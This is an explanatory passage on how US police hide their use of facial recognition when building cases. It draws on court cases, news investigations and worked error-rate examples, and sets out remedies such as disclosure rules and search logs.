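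A judge and a prosecutor argued about this in 2013 in *United States v. Lara*, a California drug case. Judge Elizabeth Laporte said she would be concerned if police could make a lawful search only because of an illegal one. The prosecutor replied that the independent-source rule covered agents who use a second technique to recreate what they found with the first, and that this did not concern him. Human Rights Watch believes that government lawyers rely on this theory when they decide not to disclose a source. If so, they are privately deciding a question that a judge should decide.

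This legal test depends on what led police to the evidence, while the test of conditional independence depends on how often the evidence would turn up if the suspect were innocent. Drugs found through an illegal tracker may be inadmissible even though they are still evidence of a crime. A witness's choice of an innocent look-alike may be lawful but add little to the face search that put the man in the line-up. To apply either test, a judge needs to know the true history of the investigation.

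Defendants who suspect a hidden source may need disclosure to get the evidence that would justify requesting it. Prosecutors have described these requests as speculation or a "fishing expedition", without saying whether a hidden source exists. They have also argued that the *Brady* duty doesn't extend to intelligence agencies, because those agencies are not part of the prosecution team. In *United States v. Collins*, a case about cyberattacks by the Anonymous movement, Judge Liam O'Grady asked why prosecutors couldn't just ask the National Security Agency: "You're acting like this is climbing Mount Everest." The prosecutors agreed to inquire, but plea bargains ended most of the case soon afterwards.

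### How often police disclose a face search

In 2018, Human Rights Watch warned in a hypothetical example that police could identify a robbery suspect with flawed face recognition, send an informant to talk to him, and then present that conversation as the start of the case. In 2024, reporters obtained records of how police describe face recognition searches.

For The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), reporters asked more than 100 police departments for their records. Thirty supplied reports and warrants covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. Police in Evansville, Indiana, said they had recognised a man from his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photographs, but their internal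 records showed that face recognition had helped.

Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result. A deputy chief said that Florida law exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure, and that the department would reveal the source if someone asked in a criminal proceeding. But a defendant who doesn't know about the search has no particular reason to ask.

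Miami's police kept detailed logs of their searches, so the reporters could measure how many people learned of the searches. The department ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only about one in 16 of the people arrested, or roughly 12 of the 186, had been told about the technology. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the reporters couldn't contact everyone. In some cases, police used the software for another purpose, such as finding a known suspect's social media account.

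Miami's state attorney told the Post that in the vast majority of cases, police had not informed her office either that they had used face recognition. Under *Brady*, prosecutors have a duty to learn of favourable evidence that the police hold, but they can't disclose evidence they don't know about. Courts also disagree about whether *Brady* covers face-recognition results.

#### What a warrant left out

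*State v. Tolbert* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025) describes how Cleveland police used face recognition to find a murder suspect and left it out of their warrant application. Street cameras had recorded a man shooting the victim in February 2024. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk near the same building. They followed him on video to a shop and sent stills from its cameras to a fusion centre, an office where police agencies share intelligence. The centre ran the stills through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from the internet, and returned Qeyeon Tolbert's name.

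The detective said in a sworn statement that police had "received an identification" through the fusion centre. The statement didn't mention face recognition, or the centre's warning that results are only leads, which investigators must verify independently. A judge issued the warrant, and police found a gun and other evidence in Tolbert's flat. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, court records show that police identified Tolbert only with the tool's help.

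In January 2025, a trial judge excluded everything the police had found. The appeals court reversed that order in September because the judge had skipped the steps that *Franks* requires. He had not decided whether the detective made a false statement knowingly or with serious doubts about its truth, or whether the rest of the application was enough to justify a search. He also had not decided whether the detective had presented an important inference as a fact, which Ohio law treats as a separate problem. The case went back to the trial court, and the state later appealed again. Civil-liberties groups and defence lawyers asked the appeals court to uphold the exclusion in the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) described the appeal as unresolved in June.

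The face search may well have been right. The warrant application said that Tolbert was on parole at the building police were already watching. Clearview matched only the face, so an innocent look-alike from anywhere on the internet would be very unlikely to live there. The address is therefore good independent evidence that Tolbert was the man in the shop, although his lawyers argued that a state database did not show him paroled to that flat. The detectives also compared the shop stills with other photographs of Tolbert "to independently verify" the match. This comparison adds much less because the software had chosen him for his resemblance to those stills.

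None of this shows that the man in the shop was the killer. The police based that conclusion on his build, hair, clothing and walk, and on where they had seen him. A judge who read only that police had received "an identification" couldn't separate the question of who the man was from whether he was the killer, or see which evidence applied to each. Leaving out the face search deprived the judge of information needed to weigh the other evidence, though it didn't make that evidence weaker.

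#### A search that prosecutors did disclose

In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the defence knew about the face search, and the dispute was over its details. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021, an informant watched video recorded two blocks away and gave police the nickname and Instagram account of a man in it. Police ran a face search on the account's profile photograph, which returned Miles. His sister and ex-girlfriend later recognised him in footage from before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

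Prosecutors argued that the face search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial and the informant's information would have led police to Miles anyway. The state's police chiefs called the search's role minimal in a supporting brief (NJSACOP, 2025). The prosecutors' argument is plausible, since a nickname and an Instagram account are useful leads on their own. But a court can't judge what police would have done without the search until it knows what the search returned.

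One search ranked Miles eighth among ten possible matches, while another returned five pictures of him in the first five places. The New Jersey State Police said they had no record of a search request in the case, so it was unclear who had run the searches. In June 2026, the court unanimously ordered prosecutors to identify the tools and materials they had used and explain how they had used them. It said that defendants in most such cases will need at least this much information. The information could help Miles challenge the witnesses' identifications or show that police had overlooked another suspect. The court did not decide whether he could also demand the software's source code.

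### Wrongful arrests

By October 2024, the Post had counted at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after false matches. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler put the number at fourteen by April 2026. The fourteenth was Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in Oklahoma on a warrant from Maryland, a state she had never visited.

Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019, was one of the earliest. The ACLU's brief lists his suit, *Parks v. McCormac*, among wrongful arrest cases, separately from disclosure disputes such as *Miles*. A false match can put an innocent person in jail even if police disclose the match.

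Several newer suits make similar allegations. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested a woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports that her complaint alleges police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, alleges that police let an algorithm "stand in for an investigation" after it flagged him as a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach.

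ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit and said that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he had identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

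### Concealment, poor records and suspicion

An arrest based on a match alone is not parallel construction, because police have not developed a second line of evidence. Not every omission is deliberate, either. A spokeswoman for police in Pflugerville, Texas, told the Post that detectives use many tools and databases and don't normally list them all in a report. That may be ordinary record-keeping, but it leaves a defendant as uninformed as a deliberate omission would.

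| Case | What the records show | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona traffic stop | Officials hid a tracker and gave the court a false starting point | How many other cases began this way |
| Coral Springs | The department told officers not to document face searches | How many defendants never found out |
| Quran Reid, Louisiana | A detective swore that "a credible source" had named Reid, when software had | Why the detective chose those words |
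| Tolbert, Cleveland | The warrant application left out face recognition | Whether the detective meant to mislead the judge |
| Miles, Jersey City | Prosecutors disclosed the search, but the State Police have no record of a request | Who ran the searches |

Reid's case comes closest to parallel construction with an AI lead. He spent six days in jail in 2022 over purchases made with stolen credit cards in a state he said he had never visited. Anyone who read the affidavit would have thought the lead came from a person who knew something about the crime, and might have asked how that person knew Reid. The useful question was how closely Reid's face matched the image. His lawyer asked it, and Reid had a mole that was missing from the image, which was enough to end the case.

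Some defence lawyers suspect that police hide their use of face recognition to avoid having to defend its reliability in court. That would explain the pattern of omissions, but the Post's records don't show the officers' motives.

### What concealment does to measurement

Suppose police follow up 100 face-search leads, of which 60 point to the culprit and 40 to innocent look-alikes. They hold a line-up for each. At the invented rates from the earlier line-up example, witnesses pick 42 of the culprits and 16 of the look-alikes. The police write up those 58 cases, and each report begins with the witness's identification.

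A court that doesn't know about the search will apply the 5% rate for ordinary suspects and expect two innocent men among these cases instead of 16. It will think that about 95% of the men identified are guilty, when the true figure is 72%.

The other 42 leads go unrecorded. An auditor can't learn from the reports, which mention neither the software nor its failures, that the software was right only 60 times in 100. Traffic stops in which police find nothing also go unrecorded, as in the earlier example of 1,000 flagged cars.

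Recall is even harder to estimate. To find out whether the software missed a culprit, someone has to know that a search took place, which photographs the database held at the time and whom the software proposed. If police record none of this, they can't detect a miss even after they identify the culprit another way.

Miami's logged counts of searches and arrests aren't enough to calculate precision. Dividing 186 arrests by 2,500 searches gives 7%, but some searches were never meant to identify anyone, some correct leads produced no arrest, and an arrest doesn't prove that a lead was correct. A conviction is better evidence, but it can rest partly on an identification that the search influenced.

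The fourteen known wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate either. If wrongly arrested people had the same one-in-16 chance of learning about the search as people arrested in Miami, fourteen known cases would imply about 224 in all. But innocent people have a stronger reason than guilty ones to ask how police found them, and Miami is only one city. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025), a summary of a later Post investigation, quotes the Post's warning that the known cases "are probably a small sample of the problem". The lack of disclosure makes that a reasonable inference, but nobody can say how small the sample is.

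### Remedies in force and proposed

#### Disclosure

Since 2022, Colorado has required police to disclose their use of face recognition, and police in Arvada gave the Post documents showing that they had done so every time. After the Post presented its findings, Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure. *Miles* now gives defendants in New Jersey a right to basic information about a search, though courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

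Disclosure works only if police tell prosecutors and somebody still has the information. After an earlier New Jersey ruling in favour of Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant, the New York police refused to hand over details of the search they had run. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and Arteaga pleaded guilty after four years in jail. He maintains his innocence and said he pleaded guilty to get back to his children.

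Human Rights Watch has called for a broader rule, asking the federal government to ban parallel construction and Congress to require full disclosure of how an investigation began, with special procedures for classified material and vulnerable informants. Such a rule would cover any AI tool without naming it. But unless judges were willing to question the agencies' accounts, it would depend on the honesty of the same agencies that now conceal their sources.

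#### Search logs and candidate lists

Disclosure in individual cases helps defendants but doesn't provide an error rate. To measure one, police need to log every search, including those that lead nowhere. A useful log would contain the image, the full ranked list, the candidates followed up, the reasons for rejecting them and the eventual outcome. An auditor could then calculate precision, preferably from leads that police confirmed or ruled out with evidence unrelated to the face.

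Keeping the lists would also allow a partial check on recall. Suppose DNA later identifies the culprits in 50 cases in which police had run a face search, and all 50 were in the database. If 35 were on the original lists, the software's recall in those cases was 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. Recall might be lower in cases that remain unsolved, but without the lists nobody could calculate it even for the solved ones.

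The log needs to include the original image and any edited version. An AI program that sharpens a blurred face can add details the camera never recorded, and a person who compares candidates with the sharpened face will rely on the same invented details as the search. AI-drafted police reports create a similar problem if a department keeps only the final text. An officer who reads the draft before testifying may repeat its mistakes, and the testimony will then look like independent support for the report.

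#### Bans on arrest from a match alone

Many police policies already forbid officers to treat a match as an identification. Osorio alleges in his complaint that his arrest broke such a policy. Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a model policy for the state's police, limits the consequences of a proven violation to internal discipline or criminal charges. A court ruling like the one in Osorio's case has more force because it exposes an officer to a lawsuit. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

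These rules do not specify what counts as corroboration. If a witness's choice of a look-alike is enough, a ban on arrests based on a match alone could encourage police to gather more evidence that depends on the match. A better rule would require evidence that the search did not select for, such as phone records. It would also require police to tell the judge about the match, so the judge can check whether the new evidence is independent of it.

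When the Post published its findings, at least 21 cities and counties, as well as Vermont, completely banned police from using face recognition. Officers in Austin and San Francisco got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, which also meant that another agency held the records.

#### Keeping checkers unaware of the lead

Police can give the face comparison or line-up to someone who doesn't know whom the software picked. This keeps the lead from influencing the checker, though it doesn't help if the software picked a look-alike. Unlike concealment, it withholds the lead only from the checker, and only during the check. The judge and the defence need to know about the lead before they decide what the check is worth.

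### Hidden leads in tax audits and science

The closest documented parallel outside criminal policing is in tax enforcement. The US Internal Revenue Service instructed agents to leave tips from the DEA's Special Operations Division out of affidavits, court proceedings and investigative files, according to a Reuters report quoted by the digital-rights group EFF. The 350-word entry was in the agency's online manual in 2005 and 2006, and the agency removed it in early 2007.

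Those tips didn't come from AI, but omitting them would mislead anyone studying the files in the same way. An analyst would credit the agency's ordinary methods with cases that came from secret tips. A model trained on the files would learn to look for whatever those taxpayers had in common on paper, because nothing in the files would show that a tip had led inspectors to them.

The evidence of parallel construction is weaker in science. GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 accepted conference papers, which suggests that some authors used AI-written references without checking them. A fabricated citation makes it look as if the authors consulted a source, but it doesn't show that they got a finding from an AI and built a separate justification to hide it. Showing that would require the authors' notes or search history from before they wrote the paper.
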